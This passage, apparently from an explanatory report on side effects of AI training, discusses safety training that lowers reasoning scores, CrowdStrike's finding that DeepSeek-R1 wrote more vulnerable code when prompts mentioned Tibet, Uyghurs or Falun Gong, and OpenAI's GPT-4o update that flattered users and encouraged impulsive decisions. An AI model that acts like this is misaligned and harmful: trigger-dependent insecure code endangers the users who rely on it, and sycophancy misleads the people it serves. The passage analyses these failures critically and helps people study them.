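For example, if g₁ is (−2, 1) and g₂ is (1, 0), the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (0, 1). The step then leaves reasoning unchanged, to a first approximation. With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 64.8, close to the original 65.5, even though its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The correction also protects only abilities that the developer includes in the reasoning data, so it would not preserve useful code comments unless someone measured them.

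All the results in the table come from researchers who added safety training to a finished open model. Companies usually mix safety data with other training and can repair losses as they go. The figures show that safety training can reduce reasoning ability, but they don't measure how much any company's own model has lost.

### Political words and insecure code

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the released model whose behaviour most resembles the sorting example. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

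The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks covering areas such as databases and cryptography. They added an irrelevant detail to the system prompt, such as the type of organisation that wanted the code or where it was based. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added detail, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. A language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

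When the prompt had no added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt specified that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning before refusing.

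The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself because each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and a few differences that large would probably arise by chance among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike found that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. But if the grader could see those words, it might have marked the code more harshly, and 85 human checks spread over so many versions would probably not reveal such a bias.

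CrowdStrike suggests the cause may be a form of emergent misalignment, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. If that training taught the model to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, their names might make its behaviour worse in general, including its code. This would be the reverse of the insecure-code experiments, with political training affecting code.

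CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. The model could have learned the association from pretraining text instead of from feedback. A tendency to refuse could also interfere with the code in responses where the model does help. A smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's responses, often showed even stronger effects. This result fits several of these explanations, because the smaller model may have learned the habit from those responses, or both models may have learned it from similar pretraining text.

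CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is risky, because it sells security products and advertises them alongside the findings. No independent replication of the full test appears to have been published, though one would be possible because DeepSeek has released both R1 and the base model it was trained from. If the base model wrote equally insecure code after the same words, feedback would be an unlikely cause. If only R1 did, the cause would be somewhere in its later training, but it would still be unclear which part.

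### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

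OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

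A small change in the weights given to different rewards can make a model more flattering. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering reply does, 1.14 to 1.10. Reinforcement learning then favours flattery wherever the same trade-off occurs, even though most thumbs-up ratings may have been for answers that were good rather than flattering.

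OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The user trial could not be an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the update had used as a reward.

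Outsiders know more about the cause here than in the other cases because OpenAI has described the changes it made. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from versions that left out one change at a time. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect. The new reward is the most likely cause because users often rate agreeable answers highly, but how much it contributed is unknown.

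### Tracing side effects to their cause

These cases show that unwanted side effects occur in released systems and that a developer's usual tests can miss them. They don't show which penalty, reward or imitated example caused a given side effect. Only a comparison of otherwise identical models could identify the cause. OpenAI's controlled test of safe completions comes closest to such a comparison, but it measured only answers to sensitive requests.
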